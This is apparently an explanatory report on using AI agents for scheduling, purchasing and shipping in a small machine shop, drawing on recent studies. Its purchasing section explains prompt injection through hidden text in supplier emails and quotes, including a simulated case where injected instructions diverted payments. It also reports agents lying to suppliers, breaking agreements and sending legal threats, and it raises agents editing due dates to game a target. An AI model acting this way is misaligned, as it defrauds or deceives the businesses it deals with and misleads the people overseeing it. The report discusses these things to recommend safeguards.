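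Larger language models may do better, but a solver handles a problem of this size almost instantly and returns only schedules that satisfy the constraints it was given. A shop therefore has little reason to let a language model write start times. If a shop does so, a short program can check the schedule and reject any start times that break a rule.

Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, added a checker of this kind and let the model try again. In their scenarios, GPT-5 planned how two to four robots would assemble three to six parts under two to four safety rules. The researchers expressed the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One type of rule says that B must not happen until A has happened:

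¬B U A, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until".

The other says that C and D must never happen at the same time:

G ¬(C ∧ D), where G means "always" and ∧ means "and".

In the bracket job, a rule of the first type could forbid sending parts to the anodiser until somebody has removed the burrs. The checker follows every sequence of events that the plan allows and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the model receives that sequence and revises the plan, up to five times.

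Over 20 trials of each scenario, the share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 50% to 92.5% with two robots, from 76% to 92% with three and from 50% to 86% with four. Some rules were still broken because the model sometimes failed to repair the plan. A shop could keep these plans off the floor by rejecting any that fail the final check.

A wrong safety rule is the greater risk, because a language model also translated the rules from English into logic. Lim and colleagues assume that an expert confirms each translation. Checking a plan takes longer as the plan grows, from 0.1 seconds with two robots to 25 seconds with four. A 25-second wait hardly matters for a daily schedule, but agents that operate machines need further safeguards.

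#### Translating a request for a solver

When several disturbances occurred together, Zhang and colleagues had their model rewrite the list of jobs and machine closures and pass it to a solver. The solver could read every output, but that does not show that the model described each disturbance correctly, because a solver will also accept a maintenance period entered for the wrong machine.

Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues gave models the harder task of writing an entire formulation, as working code, from a description in plain language. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six problems, three times each, in three set-ups, and nobody corrected the scripts before testing. A single request to the model produced a correct script in 14.8% of runs. An agent that could look up the solver's documentation succeeded in 33.3%, and a pair of agents, one writing the formulation and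 the other the code, succeeded in 59.3%.

One of the six problems, a precision machining workshop with 10 orders, 44 operations and six work centres, resembles the example shop. The goal is to reduce tardiness, with some orders weighted more heavily than others. The pair of agents solved it in all nine runs, the single agent in six and the direct request in none. No set-up produced a correct script for the most complex problem, an automated warehouse with two vehicles and two robots.

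The failures were mostly easy to see. Of the 104 incorrect scripts, 89 stopped with an error or gave unusable output, and 14 ran but found no schedule. Only one reported a false result, one better than is mathematically possible. The researchers then fixed the coding errors without changing the formulations, and the number of correct scripts rose from 58 to 121. But seven of the repaired scripts returned valid schedules that were worse than they should have been, by between 2% and 8% in six cases and by 100% in the other. An agent that keeps fixing its code until it runs would therefore solve many more problems but also produce a few errors that nobody notices.

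The researchers recognised the poor schedules because they had written correct formulations to compare them with. They point out that a manufacturer has no correct formulation to use this way and needs a separate program to check the result. A shop can also test a formulation against past production. If the solver rejects last week's production as impossible, even though the shop did it, some constraint is too strict. If it accepts a plan that the planner knows can't work, a constraint is missing.

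Changing a formulation that already works is easier than writing a new one. Grumbach and Görlitz (2026), in *APEX*, describe a scheduling system from the German company Qunevo, where both work. A planner types a request, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra turns it into changes to the formulation, and conventional software builds and checks the schedule. They tested eight requests three times each on an invented factory with four machines and six two-operation jobs.

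All 24 sessions succeeded. For example, when a planner reported that machine 1 would be out of use for the first 40 minutes, the agent entered the outage and the finishing time moved from 80 minutes to 105. A checking program confirmed that the agent had made the requested change, that the schedule followed it and that unrelated entries had stayed the same. A shop could easily do the last check itself by comparing the formulation before and after each request and showing the planner only the lines that differ.

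The requests were precise, and the developers already knew them when they wrote the agent's guidance. A planner is more likely to type "squeeze the Miller job in this week" without saying which other jobs may slip. The 24 successes show that the agent can carry out clear instructions. Grumbach and Görlitz leave ambiguous instructions for later tests.

They also asked a coding agent to add an objective and a rule that the system didn't yet support. Six of seven attempts produced code that passed every test, and the seventh ran out of time. They warn that such tests can't show whether a rule expresses what the company wants, and suggest that a company approve changes to the rules separately from the schedules those rules produce.

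#### Choosing among existing tools

In the third design, the agent selects a method, which then produces the schedule. Grumbach and Görlitz mention one such system, MASC, which its developers tested in simulations and with robots. Grumbach and Görlitz's own comparison of methods on 69 public problems shows why the choice can matter. The quickest method took 0.035 seconds on average, and its makespan was 18% above the best known from the tests. The most thorough combination took 33 seconds and came within 2%. But on problems where every job visits the machines in the same order, a standard method from a public software library did better than that combination and took about half a second.

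Zhang and colleagues let their model choose between writing a schedule itself and preparing the problem for a solver. It wrote the schedule itself in all the simple cases, as intended, but used the solver in only a third of the complex cases, when it should have used it in all of them. A fixed rule that sends every case with two or more disturbances to the solver would have avoided this error. A small shop can usually wait half a minute for a schedule, so it could also run several methods every time and keep the best valid result, instead of having the agent choose a method.

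### Trying changes in a draft first

None of these four studies used live data from a working factory. The textbook problem and the generated cases leave out most of what goes wrong in a machine shop. Lim and colleagues designed their robot scenarios for the experiment, and Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues modelled their problems on industrial settings but used synthetic data.

IBM's 2026 customer story *Driving faster, risk-aware production decisions* describes Suzhou Universal, which makes chains and precision components in China for automotive and industrial customers. With X-POWER, a local software firm, it installed agents that run on an IBM product and connect to the company's ERP system, MES and planning software. Schedulers ask for changes in ordinary language. The system applies each change in a separate draft environment, shows the old and new plans side by side and runs risk checks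 before anything reaches production.

IBM reports 70% fewer scheduling errors, which it credits to the validation steps, and a gain of more than 30% in "scheduling efficiency". The page doesn't define either measure or give the earlier number of errors, and it includes a notice that its examples are illustrative and that results will vary. The story is evidence that a manufacturer has adopted this design, but another firm can't use the figures to predict its own results.

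A small shop can get much of the same protection from a copy of the schedule that the floor doesn't see. The comparison between the copy and the live schedule should be short enough for the planner to read before she accepts the new plan. It should show which customers' dates move, which jobs change machine, how many set-ups the new plan adds and whether it affects work due to start today. For the late material, it might read: "B finishes at hour 13 instead of 5; C and A each finish one hour earlier." Before using a copy this way, the shop should check that saving it doesn't commit any changes.

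### Missing constraints and old records

Comparing draft schedules only helps if the formulation resembles the shop. The ERP system may record that an operation needs machine 4 for three hours, but not that the job needs the shop's only suitable fixture, or that one of the two machinists who can run the job is away. Grumbach and Görlitz's system has separate entries for when a machine becomes free and when a part is ready. A schedule with one finishing time for both will sometimes be wrong, because the part can be held up for inspection after the machine has moved on, or the machine can be held up for cleaning after the part has left.

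A schedule computed with a constraint missing tends to show finish dates that are too early, because adding a constraint can only delay the best possible finish or leave it unchanged. The solver makes this worse because it picks the plan with the best result out of a huge number, and that plan may well break the missing constraint. For example, if double-booking a fixture would save four hours and no constraint forbids it, the solver will tend to double-book it.

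A shop cannot list all its constraints in advance, but it can collect them by asking the planner for a reason each time she changes a draft schedule. Somebody can then add a reason such as "Only Dave can set this up" to the formulation as a constraint. Without the reason, she will probably have to make the same edit again next week. Some reasons, such as a machine that drifts on cold mornings, may be too irregular to write as a rule, and the planner will have to keep checking for those herself.

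Outdated information can cause the same kind of error. Grumbach and Görlitz cite a 2022 case study by Eriksson and colleagues in which a manufacturer updated its planning system once a day. Conditions on the floor changed faster than that, and employees repeatedly overrode the plans. In the example shop, a clerk might enter the day's progress from the job cards at five o'clock. An agent that replans at two would treat a job that began at nine as not yet started, and might move it to another machine even though half the parts are already cut.

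Each machine's status should therefore carry the time of its last update. An automatic check can block scheduling from any entry older than, say, four hours. If each update took half a minute, one person could update all 12 machines in six minutes, twice a day. Grumbach and Görlitz also propose a final check, which they have not yet built. Just before an accepted plan goes into the ERP system, it would confirm that the underlying records are still valid. This would cover a machine that breaks down while the planner is reading the draft.

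### Constant replanning and the frozen window

A solver can produce a new schedule within seconds of every data update, but people on the floor can't change their work that fast. A machinist may have already fitted the tools and laid out the bars for one job when the agent puts another job first. The new schedule might shorten the calculated makespan by ten minutes but require an extra hour of set-up.

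Some of these changes bring no benefit. With B's material due at hour 6, the sequences C-A-B and C-B-A both finish at hour 13. A solver that minimises makespan may return either, so if the agent runs it again after every small update, A and B could swap places several times before either starts. The shop can prevent this by setting the solver to choose, among equally good schedules, the one closest to the current plan.

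The more general remedy is a frozen window, a period at the start of the schedule in which the agent may not move anything. Grumbach and Görlitz's system can freeze an operation's machine, its start time or its place in the sequence, and the window can differ from machine to machine. In one test request, the agent had to keep the machine and start time of every operation beginning in the first 30 minutes and replan the rest. It did so in all three attempts, and the schedule still finished at 80 minutes.

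Freezing part of a plan can't improve the best possible result and sometimes worsens it. A shop should make the frozen window only as long as it needs to prepare tools and material, which might be one day for a short lathe job and three for a part that needs a special fixture. The window also needs exceptions for events that make the plan impossible, such as a breakdown or a missing delivery. If a frozen plan had kept B first until its bar arrived, the shop would have finished at hour 16. When such an event occurs, the agent can draft a change and the planner can decide whether to break the window.

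### The problem with a single target

An agent or solver that optimizes a single number may do so in ways the shop doesn't want. If the goal is to minimize the number of late jobs, it may keep postponing a job that is already certain to be late, because further delay doesn't change the count and makes room for jobs that can still arrive on time. If the goal is to maximize machine use, it can schedule parts that nobody has ordered. An agent that can edit due dates can eliminate lateness without producing anything sooner.

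Grumbach and Görlitz's tests show how large these trade-offs can be. When a request put machine costs first and makespan second, the cost fell from 30 units to 12, but the work took 150 minutes instead of 80. In another test, the agent moved one operation's due time up to minute 40 and raised its priority, while makespan remained the objective. The schedule still finished at 80 minutes, and the reported weighted tardiness corresponds to that operation being 40 minutes late. The software worked correctly, because a new due date doesn't change a schedule if the objective excludes due dates.

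A shop can reduce the problem by ranking its objectives, for example tardiness first, then makespan, then the number of set-ups. It can also set limits that no schedule may exceed, such as a maximum delay for any job. The draft comparison can show all the measures, including those the solver didn't try to improve. A person should approve the ranking because it determines which customers wait. The agent shouldn't be able to change the due dates and priorities that determine its results.

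### Allocating work to individual people

Scheduling machines often means scheduling the people who run them, and in the European Union this can make a system "high-risk", the AI Act's strictest category for systems it still permits. Annex III of the Act lists many high-risk systems. Point 4(b), as reproduced in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide*, includes those intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". An agent that gives a job to a particular machinist because he has been punctual, or has scrapped fewer parts than his colleagues, probably fits that description, while one that assigns an operation to machine 4 on Tuesday morning does not.

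The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, gives examples of high-risk systems. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, these include software that allocates shifts and rest periods using signals such as punctuality. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, reads the draft more broadly in *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI*, as treating shift-scheduling algorithms as high-risk unless the user can show otherwise. Assigning people by their availability or by a certificate for a machine seems safer, but "characteristics" is a broad enough term that this is open to dispute. Commission guidelines also don't bind the courts.

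A high-risk system would still be high-risk if the planner approved every assignment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, although the Act requires it for systems that are. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test is whether the system materially influences the decision, even when a manager formally makes it. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

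A shop could allocate work by individual performance without meaning to. Job cards often carry the machinist's name, so an agent that reads them can calculate that one person mills a bracket in 14 minutes and another in 20. A solver that receives separate times for each person will give the urgent jobs to the faster one. To avoid this, the shop can remove names from the cards before the agent reads them and use one average time per machine. The agent then assigns work to machines and shifts, and the planner decides who does it.

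The rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them for systems listed in Annex III, as the National Law Review reports. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. From December 2027, an employer that uses a high-risk system must have trained people oversee it and must tell the affected workers before using it. A shop that sets a general-purpose agent to allocate work by individual behaviour may also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

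## Purchasing: from a shortage to a supplier's invoice

A schedule works only if the material is in stock when each job starts. A purchasing agent works out what is missing, chooses a supplier, negotiates, sends the order, checks the invoice and pays it. Ordinary software already calculates shortages well if it has the right stock figures and units. Once the agent starts choosing a supplier, it also reads messages from outsiders, a few of whom may be trying to defraud the shop.

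### Working out the quantity

For a single job, the quantity to buy is the net requirement:

net requirement = gross need + safety stock − stock on hand − orders due.

Gross need is the material the job will use, including an allowance for scrap. Safety stock is a reserve against late deliveries and spoiled parts. Orders due include only those that will arrive in time.

A job needs 30 bars of aluminium, and the shop has 12 in stock and none on order. If the shop keeps a safety stock of five, the net requirement is 30 + 5 − 12 − 0 = 23 bars. But if eight of the 12 are already reserved for another job, only four are free and the net requirement rises to 31. An agent that reads total stock instead of free stock will order 23 bars, eight too few.

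When many jobs use the same bar, a reorder point is simpler. The software adds stock on hand to orders due, and the shop buys more when the total falls to

R = μL + zσ√L.

Here μ is the average weekly use, L is the lead time in weeks, σ is the standard deviation of weekly use (a measure of how much it varies) and z sets the size of the reserve. The first term covers normal use while the shop waits for a delivery, and the second is the reserve, called safety stock. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses the same expression for a slightly different rule that tops stock up to this level every week.

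Suppose the example shop uses an average of 10 bars a week, with a standard deviation of 4, and the supplier takes four weeks to deliver. If use follows a bell curve, a z of 1.65 covers demand during about 95% of waits for delivery. R is then 10 × 4 + 1.65 × 4 × √4 = 53.2, so the shop reorders when stock falls to 54 bars. If the ERP system still shows an old lead time of two weeks, the formula gives 30. At average use, 30 bars last three weeks, so the shop runs out a week before the delivery arrives.

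Lead times also vary. If their standard deviation is *s* weeks, the safety stock becomes z√(Lσ² + μ²s²). With an *s* of one week, the shop's safety stock rises from about 13 bars to 21. The agent doesn't need to do this calculation, but it can help by spotting a supplier's email about longer lead times and proposing a change to the record.

A wrong unit can do more damage than a wrong lead time. If the shop needs 300 feet (91 metres) of bar and the agent orders 300 metres, it buys 3.3 times as much as the shop needs. At an illustrative $16 a metre, the order comes to $4,800 instead of about $1,460. That is below the example shop's $5,000 limit, and a price check won't catch the mistake because the price per metre is right. The shop may use the extra bar eventually, but until then it has about $3,300 less cash. If the agent instead orders in feet when the shop needs metres, the shop receives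 less than a third of the material and the job stops.

To prevent both, the ERP system can store one stock unit of measure for each item, and software can make every conversion. A second check can compare the order with the net requirement and flag any difference that the supplier's pack size doesn't explain.

### Orders that have not arrived

The term "orders due" caused much of the trouble in an early test of agents that buy inventory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave nine language models $500 each to run a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Each model acted as an agent that found wholesalers, ordered by email, set prices and told a second agent when to restock the machine. Each made five attempts of up to 2,000 messages.

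Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually in the same way. The agent treated goods as delivered on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, and when restocking failed, it didn't check again later. In one run, the goods arrived after Claude 3.5 Haiku's only stock check. It accused the supplier of keeping the money and sent him daily legal threats, eventually with a deadline of one second.

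Those models are long out of date, but a shop using any model can rule out this error by treating material as stock only after a person has counted it and recorded the receipt. When an agent finds an overdue order, it can draft a polite question to the supplier for the buyer to send.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor test, which simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created both tests, estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI reports that even the top models reach only a small fraction of that. In a summer 2026 version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending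 competition* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the human estimate, because the machines competed for customers.

### Whether agents beat a fixed rule

A small manufacturer can probably use a reorder point in its existing ERP system instead of relying on an agent's judgement. Two studies from 2026 compare agents with rules of this kind.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Customer demand was modelled on six months of sales records from a real vending company. The agents chose from 1,372 products, set prices, ordered stock three days ahead and paid for each visit to a machine. The competing program followed fixed rules, setting its stock targets from the previous 30 days' sales.

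| Who ran the machines | Final net assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Fixed rules | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

The models' figures are averages of three runs. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in any run, and it did so in all three. Part of the gap comes from choosing products and prices, which a shop that buys to a bill of materials doesn't have to do. But the agents also made plain ordering errors. In one run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in 34 days. One of those products had no sales in that period and 2,158 units in the warehouse, yet the agent ordered 80 more. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than the warehouse held, corrected itself, and made the same request five days later. Shi and colleagues report these as individual cases and don't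 estimate how common such errors are. An automatic check could block any order for an item that already has, say, six months' supply.

The second study shows more clearly where the money goes. Deb and Krishnan had agents buy one product for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15 a unit, and each missed sale cost $20. Six conditions could change without notice, including demand, the supplier's health and congestion at the port. The agent saw only symptoms of these changes, such as longer waits for a berth, and had to explain how it saw the situation with every order.

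Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played 50 scenarios once. All four identified 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed much more. Deb and Krishnan scored costs on a scale where 0 matches a fixed rule that ignores all symptoms, and 1 matches a statistical program that has the same information as the agent and is also given the frequency of each disruption. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 0.49, Grok 4.5 −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro −0.23.

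The models that did worse than the rule had identified the problems but apparently paid too much to deal with them. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and it was selling only about 20 a week. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 ordered too little. It correctly reported a blocked port but counted the 104 units stuck behind it as available stock, so it ordered nothing and ended up with empty shelves for four weeks.

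These results suggest having the agent report what has changed, such as a supplier's new lead time, and using the formula to calculate the order quantity. Neither study tested this division of work, and GPT-6.1 Sol's result suggests that a fixed formula may limit the strongest models. A shop can easily compare the formula with the agent's own judgment by showing the buyer both quantities and asking the agent to justify any large difference.

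### Anchoring and the beer game

People find it hard to decide how much to buy when demand is uncertain, and some models make similar mistakes. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, now old, on the newsvendor problem, in which the buyer orders once, before knowing demand, and any leftover stock is worthless. If the buyer loses a profit of *u* on each missing unit and a cost of *o* on each leftover unit, the best order is large enough to cover demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). When *u* is larger than *o*, this usually means ordering more than average demand.

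People tend to order too close to the average. Zhao and colleagues measured this with an anchoring factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

Suppose average demand is 100 bars and the best order is 125. A buyer with an α of 0 orders 125, and one with an α of 1 orders 100. GPT-4.1's α was about 0.4, which would mean ordering 115. GPT-4o's was 1 in one version of the task, and DeepSeek-V3's was nearly 1.4, which would mean ordering 91. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no bias toward average demand. Asking Qwen 2.5 to reflect before answering cut its α from 0.70 to about 0.26, but a formula in ordinary software has no anchoring.

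Buying repeatedly from a supplier who also has to buy stock creates another problem, the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the supply chain. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from around 1960, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take about two weeks. If customers buy five cases instead of four, the retailer might order seven to rebuild its stock, and the wholesaler might then order eleven. The swings grow further when players forget what they already have on order and order it again.

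All five models that Zhao and colleagues tested produced the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass up the supply chain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the standard deviation of orders rose by a factor of up to 29 from one firm to the next. With Qwen 2.5, the two such factors were 14 and 23, and they fell to about 4 and 11 when the agents could see information about their partners.

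Newer models can do much better. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, ran the game 30 times per model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. With no special help, teams of agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students', and teams running on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% below. Costs varied widely between runs, however. GPT-5 mini's cost over 25 weeks averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run, even though the customers, prompts and rules were the same every time.

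Long and colleagues call this instability "agent bullwhip". For each week, they divided the variance of a firm's order across the 30 runs by the variance for the firm one step closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means that the variation between runs increases up the supply chain. In the Qwen-3 runs, the retailer's orders hardly varied, while the factory's varied a great deal, and the variation between runs also grew from week to week. Asking the model 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer didn't help. Long and colleagues attribute this to a poor ordering policy, which repeated sampling only reproduces.

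A fixed budget that no order could exceed worked better, cutting average costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% with Qwen-3. Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all the models, but adding five weeks of history and an analysis made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone.

A machine shop controls only one link in such a chain, so it may not get the same cost savings, but its agent's orders could still vary from run to run.

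### Choosing a supplier and negotiating

Once the shop knows the quantity, the agent can ask several suppliers for a price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, chose an offer and paid. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but outcomes got much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

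The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Microsoft's blog post on the study. Newer models may be less biased, but a shop shouldn't assume so. It can test its agent by presenting the same three quotes in different orders and checking whether the choice changes.

A shop can also remove most of the advantage a supplier gets from replying first. To do this, software holds all replies until a deadline, converts them to the same unit, adds freight and lists them by total cost and delivery date. Suppose one supplier offers the 23 bars for $1,500 on Monday and another offers them for $1,380 on Wednesday. An agent that accepts the first offer costs the shop $120. The loss is small, but nobody would notice it, and it could recur every week.

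The list should include only suppliers that a person has approved after checking their quality, certificates and bank details. This keeps an agent from buying from a fake company with a convincing website, or from a cheap seller whose bar stock lacks the material certificate a customer requires. The agent may suggest a new supplier, but a person should add it to the list.

An agent negotiating with suppliers can be lied to, and it can also lie. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with rivals and lied to suppliers in the competitive vending test. The simulation rewarded only money, whereas a machine shop may need the same metal supplier for twenty years. If the agent writes "we have a lower offer", software can require a link to the recorded quote before sending the message.

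### Instructions hidden in supplier documents

A language model receives an agent's instructions and the documents the agent reads as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. This makes prompt injection possible. A supplier's email, a PDF quote or a web page can contain a sentence addressed to the agent, perhaps in white type that a person wouldn't see, and the agent may follow it as if the shop had written it. The supplier may be innocent, because a criminal can break into its mailbox or website.

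Models differ in how well they resist manipulation. In Microsoft's simulated market, according to the same blog post, injected instructions diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the buyers ran on GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 withstood all the manipulation the researchers tried. Even so, a shop can't assume that a model that resisted last year's attacks will resist new ones.

The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to filter what agents read, but say such controls only partly reduce the risk. Their guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies recommend using agents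 only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would allow an agent to draft an order for standard bar, but probably not to pay for it.

Limiting what a deceived agent can do is a more dependable protection. If ordinary software enforces the approved-supplier list and the agent can't edit it, an injected instruction to buy from an unapproved supplier fails. An instruction to favour one approved supplier could still work. To prevent that, one step can extract only the price, quantity and date from each quote, and a fixed formula can use those values to rank the offers. Someone should still compare the extracted values with the original quote, since hidden text could alter them too.

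### Matching and paying the invoice

Before paying, the shop should compare the order, the receipt and the invoice, a check accountants call a three-way match. Ordinary software can do this once the agent has copied the invoice's details into data fields. The table shows the results for some illustrative cases.

| Case | Order | Receipt | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delivery | 23 bars at $60 | 20 bars | 23 bars at $60 | Stops: the supplier billed for three missing bars |
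| Price rise | 23 bars at $60 | 23 bars | 23 bars at $66 | Stops: the total is $138 too high |
| Invented invoice | None | None | 10 bars at $60 | Stops: no order exists |
| Wrong unit | 300 metres | 300 metres | 300 metres | Passes: all three records repeat the mistake |
| New bank account | 23 bars at $60 | 23 bars | 23 bars at $60, payable to a new account | Passes, unless software also checks the account |

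A three-way match finds disagreements between the purchase order, the receipt and the invoice, so it can't find an error that was already in the order. It also requires independent records. If the agent fills in the receipt from the supplier's delivery note, the match compares the supplier's invoice with the supplier's own delivery note. A person at the loading door should count what arrived and enter the number.

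Fake requests to change a supplier's bank details are a common form of payment fraud, with or without agents. A criminal poses as a real supplier, often writing from that supplier's hacked mailbox, and says the supplier has moved to a new bank. The next invoice may be genuine in every other respect. An agent that updates supplier records from emails could make the change within seconds, even if the email contains no hidden instruction, because the request looks routine. The shop may find out only when the real supplier asks for its money, and by then the bank may be unable to recover the payment.

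When an email changes a supplier's bank details, somebody at the shop should confirm the new account by calling the supplier on a number from an old record or a signed contract. They shouldn't rely on a number in the email or on an incoming call, since either may come from a criminal. The agent shouldn't be able to edit bank details, and software should hold all payments to the new account until a named person has recorded the call. As an illustration, if three suppliers change banks in a month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take half an hour and protect every later payment to those suppliers.

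Ordering and paying should also be separate jobs, so that deceiving one person or agent isn't enough to complete a fraud. In the example shop, the buyer could approve orders, a storekeeper could record deliveries and the bookkeeper could release payments. If agents help with both ordering and paying, each needs its own login, and the ordering agent should have no access to the bank account. Anthropic's shop experiment suggests that two agents running on the same model may be deceived by the same message, so a person should make the final release of payments. If the buyer is also the bookkeeper, the owner can release payments once a week from a list that puts new payees and changed bank accounts at the top.

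## Shipping, and how one error passes through the whole order

Once the brackets are ready, a shipping agent can compare carriers, book a collection and prepare the label and customs papers. It can also answer the customer's questions about delivery and find another route if the goods are late. Booking a carrier and releasing the goods are both commits. Most shipping mistakes result in a fee or a few days' delay, but some break the law, and the example shop counts those as serious errors regardless of the amount of money involved.

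| Task | Error that costs money | Error that may break the law |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a carrier | Pays for next-day delivery on a job with a week to spare | Books solvents or batteries as ordinary goods |
| Book a collection | Enters 18 kg for a 180 kg pallet, so the carrier adds a surcharge | Seldom any |
| Prepare labels and customs papers | Swaps the labels on two pallets | Declares a wrong tariff code, origin or value |
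| Answer delivery queries | Promises Thursday when the carrier's tracking page shows Friday | Emails a controlled drawing to someone abroad |
| Reroute late goods | Buys air freight for a customer who would have waited | Sends goods to a country for which the shop has no export licence |

Whether a part needs an export licence can depend on its design, destination, user and intended use. A plain-looking bracket designed specially for a military aircraft may need one, and its drawing may not mention the aircraft. The United States and the European Union keep lists of controlled goods that are separate from their tariffs, so a correct tariff code doesn't show whether a part needs a licence. American regulators can fine an exporter who didn't know it needed one. Software should therefore not print an export label until a named person has recorded a licence decision for that part, customer and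 country.

### How well models choose tariff codes

The tariff code identifies the goods for customs and so determines the duty. Most countries use the same first six digits, set by the Harmonized System, and then add their own, for a total of up to ten in the United States.

*ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested six models, including a Llama model trained for the study on other rulings, on product descriptions drawn from 200 US customs rulings. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 products from online shopping, and the systems it tested included agents that could search the web. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 632 products through six fixed stages, including extracting each product's material and comparing candidate codes with the tariff's legal notes.

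| System | Test | Six digits correct | Ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 200 rulings | 55.5% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 trained on rulings | 200 rulings | 57.5% | 40% |
| Best web-searching agent, using GPT-5 | 632 products | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Six-stage system, using Qwen3.6-plus | 632 products | 64.2% | Not tested |
| Human experts | 632 products | Not reported | 95% |

None of these tests used a set of products typical of a machine shop's exports. Importers tend to ask for a ruling when a product is hard to classify, so the products in the rulings are probably harder than average, and the other test covers consumer goods. Yuvraj and Devarakonda's employer sells a tariff tool. Newer models may do better.

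Some of the "correct" answers are disputable too. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues reviewed the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the published six-digit code. A language model judged each case first, and a customs expert then confirmed or changed its judgement. The expert sided with the system in 96 cases and with the published code in 34. In another 83, professionals could reasonably disagree, and 13 had a faulty description or label. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct raises the system's accuracy to 81.5%. (The paper gives about 85.8%, which doesn't follow from its counts.) The team was reviewing its own system, so even 81.5% may be too high.

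The system sometimes put a part in a general category for parts when the rules required the category of the machine it belonged to. This recurring mistake matters particularly to machine shops. The example shop's bracket could be classified as an article of aluminium or as part of a particular machine, depending on what the customer will bolt it to.

Models can also invent codes. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) distinguishes outputs that don't have six digits from six-digit numbers that don't exist in the tariff. Looking the code up in the current tariff catches both, but it can't catch a real code that belongs to another product.

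A shop that makes the same parts repeatedly can avoid most of this risk. A customs broker or trained employee classifies each part once, and the agent then looks up the code by part number and revision. For a new part, the agent can suggest several codes for a reviewer to consider. Seeing several helps because the six-stage system's first choice was right for 64% of products, but its first three choices included the right code for 78%.

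The list has to be right, because a wrong entry repeats the error on every shipment. Suppose a code carries 2.5% duty when the correct one carries 6%. On each $8,000 shipment of brackets, the importer underpays by $280, so after 50 shipments it owes $14,000, before any penalty. Unless the shop agreed to deliver with duty paid, the importer is usually the customer, and the shop may lose that customer over the error.

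### Freight documents and bookings

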